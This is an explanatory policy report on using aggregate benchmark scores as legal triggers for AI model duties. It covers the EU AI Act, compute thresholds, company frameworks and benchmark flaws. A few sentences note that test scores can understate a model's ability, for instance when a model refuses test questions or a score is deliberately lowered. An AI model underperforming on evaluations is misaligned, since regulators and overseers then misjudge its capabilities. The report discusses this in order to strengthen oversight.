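# Single-number capability scores as regulatory triggers for AI models

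## What a capability trigger is and why regulators want one number

A capability trigger is a rule that places extra duties on the provider of an AI model when the model's results on a set of tests exceed a fixed value. Legislators consider such rules because duties such as safety testing, incident reporting and protection against theft cost too much to impose on every model. Public leaderboards list thousands of models, and most are very unlikely to cause large-scale harm.

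A trigger is a measurable condition that brings duties into force, and the threshold is the value at which it does so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and applies more regulatory scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. Such rules are common outside AI. In the United States, a bank with $250 billion or more in assets faces heightened scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, and a business with less than $500,000 in annual revenue is exempt from certain record-keeping duties.

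### From test results to duties

Someone has to measure a model's capability before it can be compared with a threshold, whereas a bank's assets are already recorded in its accounts. That means choosing tests, running the model on them and combining the results into one score. The provider or the regulator then compares the score with the threshold, and duties follow if the model is over it.

The tests are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a set way of marking the answers. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A benchmark suite is the set of benchmarks used for the trigger. A model's capability profile is its separate results by ability or domain, and its capability score is the single number a formula calculates from them. Suppose a model answers 80% of science questions correctly and solves 40% of programming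 tasks. Those two percentages are its profile, and a plain average gives it a score of 60. A model that gets 60% on both has the same score. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* divides the profile into four cognitive domains, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, then combines the results into one measure of generality.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose a capability score for use in law in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. They wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it does not state the Commission's position. Their example covers more than 30 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), MATH-level-5 (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). A formula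 combines the four results into a weighted score, and the threshold is the score of a reference model. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration and left the actual choice to the enforcement authority.

The proposal concerns general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. European law defines these as models that are trained on a large amount of data, display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. This generality makes it difficult to choose tests. A regulator can test a model for reading X-rays on X-rays, but a general-purpose model has no single job to be judged on.

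A capability score is therefore a proxy that regulators measure in place of the likelihood and scale of harm, which nobody can yet measure directly.

### The appeal of a single number

Providers want to know early whether a law applies to them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, connect ease of measurement with legal certainty, since a quantity that is easier to measure leaves less room for dispute about which models fall under a rule. A profile of separate scores leaves more room for dispute. If a model is ahead of its rivals in mathematics and behind them in programming, someone has to decide which counts for more, and the provider cannot foresee the decision. A published formula sets the weights in advance and uses the same ones for every provider, so two models with the same results are treated the same.

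A single number would also let providers assess their own models. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider publishing the benchmarks, the method and the reference model so that providers can work out where their models stand. The authority would then also have to publish detailed instructions for running the tests. They expect the expense to be modest, since developers normally run benchmarks anyway. A tiered procedure would reduce it further, because a model that performs poorly on individual benchmarks would not need to go through the rest.

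Self-assessment has a poor precedent, though. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which companies publish nothing and outsiders cannot tell whether they had to. A single number helps with this problem only if someone outside the company can check it.

### Two kinds of error

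Any regulatory threshold may cover a harmless model, which burdens a company without improving safety, or miss a dangerous one, which leaves the public exposed. Policy writers call these errors overinclusion and underinclusion.

Some error is unavoidable because, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, most risks vary continuously while a threshold divides models into two groups. The EU AI Act currently sets its threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. A model at 9.9 × 10²⁴ and a model at 1.01 × 10²⁵ differ by about 2%. No one would expect the second to be much more dangerous, yet by default only its provider takes on the additional duties. The choice of quantity adds further error, because regulators have to use something they can count, and part of the risk can't be counted.

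Moving the line reduces one error but increases the other. Heim and Koessler compare positions relative to the frontier, the most advanced models of the day, which in 2024 took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations to train. A line above the frontier covers only the few models most likely to be dangerous and may miss others. A line one order of magnitude below the frontier leaves a wide margin of safety, but it has the greatest chance of burdening companies whose models turn out to be harmless. To reduce both errors at once, a regulator needs a measure that ranks models by danger more accurately than training compute does. This is the main reason for interest in capability scores.

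The harm from an error also depends on what a company must do once its model crosses the threshold. A company loses little if it notifies an authority needlessly, but it may lose a great deal if it must restrict a harmless product. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend pairing crude proxies with light, provisional duties and reserving burdensome or final duties for better proxies.

### Training compute, the number in use now

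Regulators can draw a line through many quantities. Bommasani and colleagues sort them into four kinds and give each a counterpart from older regulation.

| What the line measures | Example for AI | Counterpart elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US businesses with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping injury logs |
| The cost of development | Training compute | US plants need a permit if they can emit 100 or 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant |
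| The model | Benchmark results | US limit of 100 parts per million of lead in accessible parts of children's products |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | Extra EU scrutiny for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users |

They advise against basing triggers on the developer, since companies with few staff can build very influential models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. AI law has so far relied mostly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

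Training compute is simple to estimate. For a language model, the usual formula is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training data). A model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. Compute can also be estimated from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip executes 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, so about 53,000 of them running at full speed would reach the threshold in a week.

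Heim and Koessler defend compute largely on practical grounds. Developers plan and budget for a training run, so they can estimate its compute before it starts, and a law can attach duties to the run. The company that supplies the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also rises with cost. They estimate that the hardware costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, so a suitably placed threshold spares start-ups and universities. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold, using the same methods, ends up with a weaker model.

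The link with danger is less direct. Scaling laws describe regular relationships between compute and loss, the error in a model's predictions. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic before performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk". They recommend using it as a first filter to select models for closer examination, after which capability evaluations help determine which safety measures the provider must take.

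Compute has become less reliable even as a filter since legislators adopted it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, argued this in a 2025 essay written with policy staff at Google DeepMind. When the EU drafted its law, 90–99% of training compute went into pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now get large gains from other methods, most clearly from reasoning training, a later stage that teaches a model to work through problems at length. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1, which it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. Its best guess is that this took less than 10% additional compute. Accuracy rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA-diamond and from 50% to 95% on MATH-level-5. Part of the gain comes from letting o1 spend longer on each question, which training compute doesn't include.

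Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one's outputs, causes a different problem because regulators typically count only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its compute. Synthetic data, training text that other models generate, raises a similar question. Generating it took roughly a quarter of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU's rules count such compute, but the American executive order of 2023, since revoked, did not. Epoch AI argues that periodic changes to the compute threshold would be enough if only pre-training were becoming more efficient. They are unlikely to be enough when the methods change, because nobody understands well how much capability each kind of compute adds.

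The most recent measurements partly support both positions. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied the MMLU-Pro results of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and separated the effect of compute from those of release date and developer. Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but only 32% of the variation across all 809 models. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. At that ratio, an efficient model trained with about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, far below the EU threshold, could match the MMLU-Pro score of an inefficient one trained with 10²⁵.

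Compute thus identifies the most advanced models fairly well but ranks the rest poorly. The frontier result matters more for a filter aimed at the most advanced models, but Mertens and colleagues derive it from only two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which were the top models at the start and end of their period. The compute figures for large proprietary models are also outside estimates, though scale remains the dominant factor when those estimates are dropped. The study excluded ten reasoning models because it lacked data on the compute they use while answering. Including them makes progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, though scale still matters most. Epoch AI's objection is mainly about reasoning models, so the study cannot settle it.

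Later writing in 2026 mostly adds to the doubts without discarding compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Beyond Training* (2026), published in September, keeps training compute as a pre-screen but raises the possibility that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could, with enough computing at the time of use, do what would otherwise take 10²⁶. The EU threshold is also catching more models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to exceed it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. A fixed threshold can therefore catch too many models as large training runs become common, while missing small models that have become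 more capable.

### What a capability score adds and gives up

A capability score measures the result of training, while compute measures an input. Better data, distillation and reasoning training all affect test results, even if the operations behind them were never counted. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that capability can depend heavily on data quality, which a FLOP count does not measure. A frontier model trained with little compute could therefore exceed a capability threshold while staying below a compute threshold. The score is still a proxy for danger, which also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

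No one can test a model before it exists, and Heim and Koessler regard forecasts of capability as highly unreliable. A capability trigger therefore comes too late for duties that apply during training, such as how the developer selects data or protects the model from theft. Even tests on the finished model may come too early, because the full range of its capabilities may become clearer only after it is on the market, according to *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act.

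Test results are also easier to manipulate than compute. A developer may be able to lower a benchmark score without losing much real ability, and a low score may instead reflect poor prompting by the tester. High scores also need careful interpretation. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency varied 186-fold on MATH-level-5, compared with 41-fold on MMLU-Pro, and suspect that some developers had aimed their training at mathematics.

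Experts disagree about whether capability scores or compute figures are easier to verify. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders can reproduce test results, whereas confirming compute may require monitoring the developer's computers. Heim and Koessler consider capability much harder to check, because the checker needs expertise and access to the model, and no mature profession of independent testers exists. Which is easier probably depends on whether the model has been released. Before release, only the developer and those it gives access can run the tests, while a chip supplier can already confirm the compute. After release, anyone with access to the model can repeat the tests, but the evidence about compute remains in the records of the developer and its supplier.

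## Where laws and company policies use capability scores

No jurisdiction appears to use an aggregate capability score as an automatic trigger. The European Union comes closest, because its AI Act defines the most heavily regulated models by what they can do. But the Act uses training compute to identify those models and lets the European Commission add benchmarks later. American state laws also use compute. Most AI companies describe dangerous capabilities in words, though at least one has promised to act if a model reaches a particular benchmark score.

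### The EU definition and its compute presumption

The EU's additional duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Providers of these models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce risks across the EU. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Developers who release a model openly and free of charge are normally exempt from some documentation duties, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that they lose this exemption once the model is classed as having systemic risk.

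Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model can be classified as having systemic risk in two ways. It may have high-impact capabilities, which evaluators should establish with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks", or the Commission may decide that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities only by comparison with the most advanced models. Neither article names a benchmark, a passing score or a formula for combining results.

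Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but the provider can rebut the presumption. A model below the threshold may also have such capabilities, and under the wording of Article 51 it would then be classified as a model with systemic risk.

Until further rules exist, compute alone determines whether a provider must notify the European Commission, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers must report models above 10²⁵ FLOP and large modifications of models with high-impact capabilities, which generally means modifications that use more than a third of the original training compute. A developer that matched the leading models with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would not have to notify the Commission, so the Commission would have to discover the model and designate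 it. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Commission takes a similar approach to deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. It sets an indicative figure of 10²³ FLOP of training compute for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. A model's actual abilities can override this figure. For example, a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission prefers compute for now, partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily, but a footnote leaves open the use of benchmarks in future.

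### How a capability score could enter EU law

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the thresholds and "supplement benchmarks and indicators" as technology develops. The Commission would do this through delegated acts, which are secondary laws that the Act empowers it to adopt. The EU could therefore write a capability score into law without reopening the whole Act.

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls the compute figure an "initial threshold" and treats compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" of capability. (Recitals give the reasons for an EU law and guide its interpretation.) Under the recital, thresholds and benchmarks, including any that are added, should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. Systemic risk is the hardest of these to predict, because scores on mathematics and science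 questions may track general ability well but still be poor predictors of, for example, a model's usefulness in a cyberattack.

Both the article and the recital refer to supplementing the compute threshold, which suggests an addition to it more than a substitute for it. The simplest addition would be a second presumption, so that a model enters the class if either its compute or its capability score is high enough. This would catch the efficient model in the example above. A mediocre model trained with a great deal of compute would stay in the class under the compute presumption, unless the Commission raised the compute threshold or accepted an argument from the provider.

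The Commission already has expert research to draw on for the choice. The Joint Research Centre coordinated a pool of outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025, and released six of their studies in October 2025. The proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues covers high-impact capabilities. Others examine compute thresholds, behavioural changes in modified models, safety benchmarks and a model's reach among users. The experts' work informed the 2025 guidelines, which nevertheless kept compute as the only trigger for notification.

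### Notification and rebuttal

Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate their compute before the main training run begins. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures, for instance 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and explains the method. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold should keep monitoring its compute during training and for the rest of the model's life.

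A capability score would fit this timetable badly. The two weeks could start only when the provider ran the tests or could reasonably foresee the result, so the provider would have a reason to delay testing unless the rules set a date. The Commission would also have to specify which version of the model counts. It treats all of a provider's work on a model from the start of the main training run, including later fine-tuning, as the life of one model. Compute adds up over that life, but a benchmark result applies only to one version with particular tools, and a later version may score much higher.

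When it notifies the European Commission, a provider may contest the presumption by arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission expects this argument to include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, its training data and methods, and the tools they expect it to use. The Commission considers both the scores and how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model has middling results has a better case at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²⁶ FLOP.

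The provider carries the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The guidelines give no score that would be low enough, so the provider cannot work out the outcome in advance, which it could do under a capability trigger. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments and end only when the Commission informs the provider that it has accepted them. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

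The Commission will not exclude a model with high-impact capabilities from the class on the grounds that its provider has added safeguards or plans to. Safeguards only help the provider meet its duties after the model is classified. A capability score for this purpose should presumably reflect the model without its safeguards, since a model that refuses to answer test questions could appear less capable than it is.

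### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also use its judgement to add a model to the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Recital 111 mentions several of them: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, and the model's autonomy, scalability and access to tools. Point (e) of the annex also includes benchmarks and evaluations of capability. For the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the Commission has indicated that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", though it describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

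The Commission could designate a small but capable model that falls below the compute threshold. It could also designate a widely used model with unremarkable scores, since Article 51 allows it to act on a model's impact as well as its capabilities.

The Commission can amend Annex XIII by delegated act, so it could add a particular capability score to the annex without making it an automatic trigger. Providers would find the outcome harder to predict than with an automatic trigger, but a poorly designed or manipulated score would do less damage because the Commission could weigh other evidence against it. A provider that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before requesting reassessment, and the European Commission requires "objective, detailed and new reasons". The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models in the class, while protecting trade secrets.

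### Whether high capability is enough

Under Article 51, a model with high-impact capabilities "shall be classified" in the systemic-risk class, but Article 52(2) lets the provider show that such a model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". The Act's definition of systemic risk also requires more than capability. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm, and must be able to spread along the value chain (the sequence of companies that build on a model).

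The Commission allows a provider to argue either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities or that the model has them but poses no systemic risk. The guidelines describe the second case as possible but atypical and give no example. Under this reading, a high capability score would put the burden of proof on the provider but would not settle the model's classification.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to linking systemic risk to the most advanced models. They argue that manipulation, discrimination and false answers can cause widespread disruption even when the model isn't at the frontier. They borrow from finance, where a crisis spreads through the connections between institutions. Several financial firms might use individually unremarkable models with similar training data, and all make the same mistake during a market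 shock. The EU's threshold could likewise miss a small system deep inside critical infrastructure but would cover a large model that few people depend on.

Replacing compute with a capability score would not answer this objection, since both measure one model in isolation. Hacker and colleagues would consider the scale of the harm, collective and irreversible effects, and the complexity that lets failures spread. These depend heavily on how people and institutions use a model, so a developer could hardly check them before release the way it can run a benchmark.

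A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu recommends that the Commission interpret the extra duties more narrowly, as covering only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. It also recommends exploring thresholds based on factors other than compute, including capability. The Act's wording supports this narrower interpretation because it ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities and measures those against the most advanced models, so Hacker and colleagues are in effect asking for the law to be changed.

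### The EU position in October 2026

Early in 2026 the Commission seemed more likely to change the compute threshold than to introduce a capability score. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and moved work on systemic-risk criteria into a lower category, along with energy reporting and codes of practice. It was unclear whether the Commission had ruled out adopting those lower-category items in 2026.

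Bertuzzi reports that by April, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the compute threshold. No commitment to do so has become public since. The AI Act amendments that took effect on 27 July mainly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the law. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

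Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate providers of general-purpose models under the EU AI Act, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so the choice of threshold now has financial consequences for companies near it. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

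Limited staffing gives the Commission a practical reason to rank models by capability. Its AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget, but tens of models may soon exceed the compute threshold. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. A capability score could help the Office choose them without a change in the law. But providers would have less warning of an informal ranking than of a published rule, and less opportunity to contest it.

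### Comparisons under the Code of Practice

The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can use to demonstrate compliance. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), reduces some of a provider's duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The provider need not publish a summary of its Model Report, which describes its risk assessment results and safeguards. It also need not bring in independent external evaluators if the model is already proven comparably safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The comparison matters only after a model has entered the systemic-risk class.

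The Code describes a similar model as one with "materially similar capabilities, propensities, and affordances", as far as the provider can tell from public and private information. Propensities are what a model tends to do, and affordances are what its tools and surroundings allow it to do. Two models with the same aggregate capability score might differ in both, so the score alone could not establish that they are similar.

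The Code also specifies which versions of a model a provider must consider. A provider must use single versions when comparing models, but its more general risk assessment must consider all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A capability trigger would need a similar instruction, because a provider that could submit any version could choose one with fewer tools or less additional training.

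*Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template for company policies available from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a different comparison. It applies one security requirement only if a model is at least as capable as some open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. Taken literally, this would cover almost every model, since almost all are at least as good as the weakest open-weight one. The requirement is presumably meant to exempt models weaker than some open-weight rival, because a thief would gain little from stealing them.

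Even then, a provider would need to know how to treat a model that is worse than the open-weight rival at mathematics but better at programming. An aggregate score might exempt the model, because its formula combines both abilities into one number. Comparing each ability separately would keep the security requirement in force, which seems safer if a thief would want the model for its programming skill.

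### American state laws

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also relies on training compute. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a paper on the website of the law firm Cravath, mentions capability benchmarks among other ways to sort models, such as by revenue, number of users, uses and parameter count. The paper questions whether definitions based on training compute can last as new architectures make training more efficient.

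Benchmark scores could gain legal force in California indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how the company identifies and manages severe risks. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). If a company promised to add safeguards at a certain score, the state could in principle hold it to that promise. It is unclear what counts as a violation, but a company would find it harder to dispute that it broke a numerical commitment than a vague one. The law may therefore discourage companies from publishing exact thresholds.

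### Company policies

Exact thresholds are rare in AI companies' frameworks. Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

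The marks depend partly on the assessors' judgement, and the criteria follow earlier work by one of the study's authors. The missing conditions are easier to verify because anyone can read the frameworks. The assessment covers only written commitments, and a company may use stricter numerical thresholds internally than it publishes.

Stelling and colleagues want companies to pair two measurable thresholds, one indicating the level of risk and the other indicating how well safeguards work. A company that reached the first would have to meet the second, or pause development or deployment until it could. A capability score could serve as the first threshold. The company would still have to justify the pair with risk modelling, which analyses how a capability could lead to harm and why the safeguards would keep the remaining risk acceptable.

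Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, committed in its 2024 safety policy to put a full system of dangerous-capability tests in place once a model exceeded 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. The trigger is clear, although it uses a single benchmark rather than an aggregate score. However, 50% has no evident connection to a particular harm. A model could exceed it without being able to attack a computer network, or acquire dangerous knowledge of biology without reaching it. This weakness matters less for a rule that leads only to further testing than for one that decides whether the company can release a model.

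Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for new dangerous-capability tests after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts raw compute for improvements in algorithms. This addressed part of the problem with raw FLOP, because a more efficient training method raised the figure even if the number of operations didn't change. The company then had to examine individual capabilities before deciding on safeguards.

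Some companies also judge their risks relative to their competitors. For example, a company might treat a dangerous capability as less serious if a rival's model already has it. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards across the industry, because each company could cite the others' releases to justify relaxing its own commitments.

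## Choosing the benchmarks and replacing them

Any capability score depends on its tests, and good tests do not stay useful for long. Hobbhahn and colleagues give five criteria for choosing benchmarks and suggest six that could be used under the EU AI Act. By the autumn of 2026, about a year after publication, leading testers had dropped or criticised at least half of the six. An authority that adopts a capability score will therefore have to replace its tests regularly, and each replacement changes what a given score means.

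### The selection criteria

The benchmarks should be generally accepted, broad, unsaturated, publicly available and affordable. As signs of acceptance, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest more than 100 citations or regular use in companies' comparisons of leading models. They concede that such signs are arbitrary and easy to cherry-pick, so they leave the final decision to whichever body selects the tests. Citation counts also favour older tests. In July 2025 the paper behind HumanEval had 5,561 citations and the one behind MMLU-Pro had 516, yet HumanEval was the test Hobbhahn and colleagues most suspected of having become too easy. Relying on companies' own comparisons gives the regulated companies some influence over the choice.

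For breadth, a benchmark should measure general ability or test a skill that the rest of the suite misses. A suite of only mathematics tests would fail this criterion. The six suggested benchmarks cover knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, but none measures how well a model works in languages other than English.

A benchmark is probably too expensive or slow if running it on a model of similar quality costs more than $1,000 or takes one skilled person more than three days. The selecting body would then specify a cheaper or quicker subset of its tasks. The number of tasks $1,000 buys depends heavily on the model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models and publishes an index of the combined results, reported average costs per task of $7.63 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and $0.18 for OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. At those rates, $1,000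 pays for about 130 tasks with the first model and 5,500 with the second.

The limit is therefore tightest for the most capable models, whose developers can most easily afford to exceed it. An authority could allow more expensive tests at the final stage without burdening small companies, because the tiered procedure would already have exempted most of them. In the illustrative version, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. This rule would have exempted 19 of the 33 models in the proposal's table, including DeepSeek-R1, whose test run was faulty.

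### The six suggested benchmarks

| Benchmark | What it tests | Concern in the 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects, with ten answer options per question | May be close to saturation |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert more than 30 minutes | Some questions may be unanswerable or have wrong answer keys |
| MATH-level-5 | The hardest of five levels of competition mathematics | The four easier levels are probably saturated |
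| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | May already be saturated |
| SWE-bench Verified (subset) | Fixing faults in real software projects | The full set of 500 tasks may cost too much |
| MLE-bench (subset) | Machine-learning engineering | The full set may cost too much |

The last two benchmarks test a model as an agent, with tools such as a code editor. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider at least one such test necessary, but their worked example leaves both out, so its scores don't directly measure how well a model acts as an agent.

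One proposal for saving money is to run only 50 representative tasks of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Each task then counts for two percentage points instead of 0.2, so a single lucky or unlucky attempt has ten times the effect on the score.

### When a test becomes too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score too high for it to distinguish between them. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose treating a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models all score within one percentage point of the maximum.

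HumanEval is not saturated under this rule. The three highest-ranked models in the table, all from OpenAI, scored 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.9%. The benchmark has 164 problems, so the best model failed about five and the third about ten. The rule would apply only if each of the three failed at most one. Yet according to the proposal, HumanEval may no longer meaningfully distinguish frontier models. An authority needs to know how far apart the models are, but the rule measures only how close they are to the maximum score.

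In the table, the scores of GPT-4o and the eight models ranked above it differed by up to 48 percentage points on MATH-level-5 and 28 on GPQA-diamond, but by at most 15 on HumanEval and 13 on MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro separated these models least, even though none scored above 81.3% on it.

Test conditions also affect whether a benchmark looks saturated. The best published results on MMLU-Pro mostly came from elaborate set-ups, such as 32 worked examples in the prompt and eight attempts at each question. Under the proposal's standard procedure, the model gets no examples, and Hobbhahn and colleagues expected the test to remain useful under those conditions. An authority would have to apply the saturation rule to results from its own procedure, because companies' advertised scores could make a test look saturated too early.

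Artificial Analysis judges saturation by whether a test still separates the leading models. In June 2026 it removed IFBench, a test of how well models follow instructions, because the test no longer separated those models well enough (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It removed GPQA Diamond in September, after declaring it saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model released that month, had a reported score of 96%. Under the one-point rule, which requires three models at 99%, the benchmark would not yet have counted as saturated.

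Faulty questions can make that level unreachable. If the answer key is wrong for 4% of a test's questions, a perfect model might score only about 96%. The proposal lets the regulator lower the maximum in such cases, but someone first has to find out how many questions are faulty.

The suggested suite aged quickly, judging by Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In August 2025, two months before the proposal appeared, the company removed MATH-500, which draws on the same collection as MATH-level-5 but also includes easier problems. In January 2026 it removed MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench, the benchmark on which Magic had based its safety commitment. VentureBeat reported at the time that tests were becoming obsolete almost as quickly as models improved.

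A regulator can sometimes keep a test that a leaderboard has to drop, because the regulator only needs to separate models just below the threshold from those just above it, not rank the best models. HumanEval could still help with a threshold set well below the frontier. The EU definition gives regulators little scope to keep old tests, because it compares models with the most advanced ones. If the threshold rises with the frontier, the tests have to get harder too.

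### Faulty questions

None of the five criteria requires checking that a benchmark marks answers correctly. Hobbhahn and colleagues prefer MMLU-Pro to the original MMLU partly because its answer keys are better, but they treat errors mainly as a reason to lower the maximum score.

SWE-bench Verified shows how serious the errors can be. OpenAI released this version of the benchmark in 2024 after human reviewers checked the tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and abandoned the benchmark as a measure of coding ability. The audit covered 138 tasks that models often failed and found that the automatic tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the tasks during training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

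These two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only a particular solution, a model that devises a different but correct one fails, while a model that remembers the official solution from its training data passes, so the score partly measures memory. The cheaper version would not avoid the problem, because a representative subset of 50 tasks would contain about eight faulty ones.

Smaller faults are also common. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis raised the time limit for marking SciCode, a scientific programming test, from 60 to 300 seconds because correct but slow programs had been failing. It also corrected errors in the answer keys of a test on long documents. Such changes can move the overall score even when the questions stay the same. In August the company upgraded the AI models that mark three of its tests and updated a fourth test. Most models' scores changed by less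 than a point, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

A gain of 2.7 points could bring an unchanged model over a legal threshold. An authority would need to decide in advance whether marking corrections apply to earlier results. If they do, providers can't rely on results they have already received, but if they don't, the authority may have to enforce duties it knows resulted from a marking error.

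### Public questions and contamination

Providers need the questions to assess their own models, so Hobbhahn and colleagues want all the test data to be downloadable when providers do this, not just accessible through an online service. But public questions can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Contamination can happen by accident, since developers collect much of their training text from the web.

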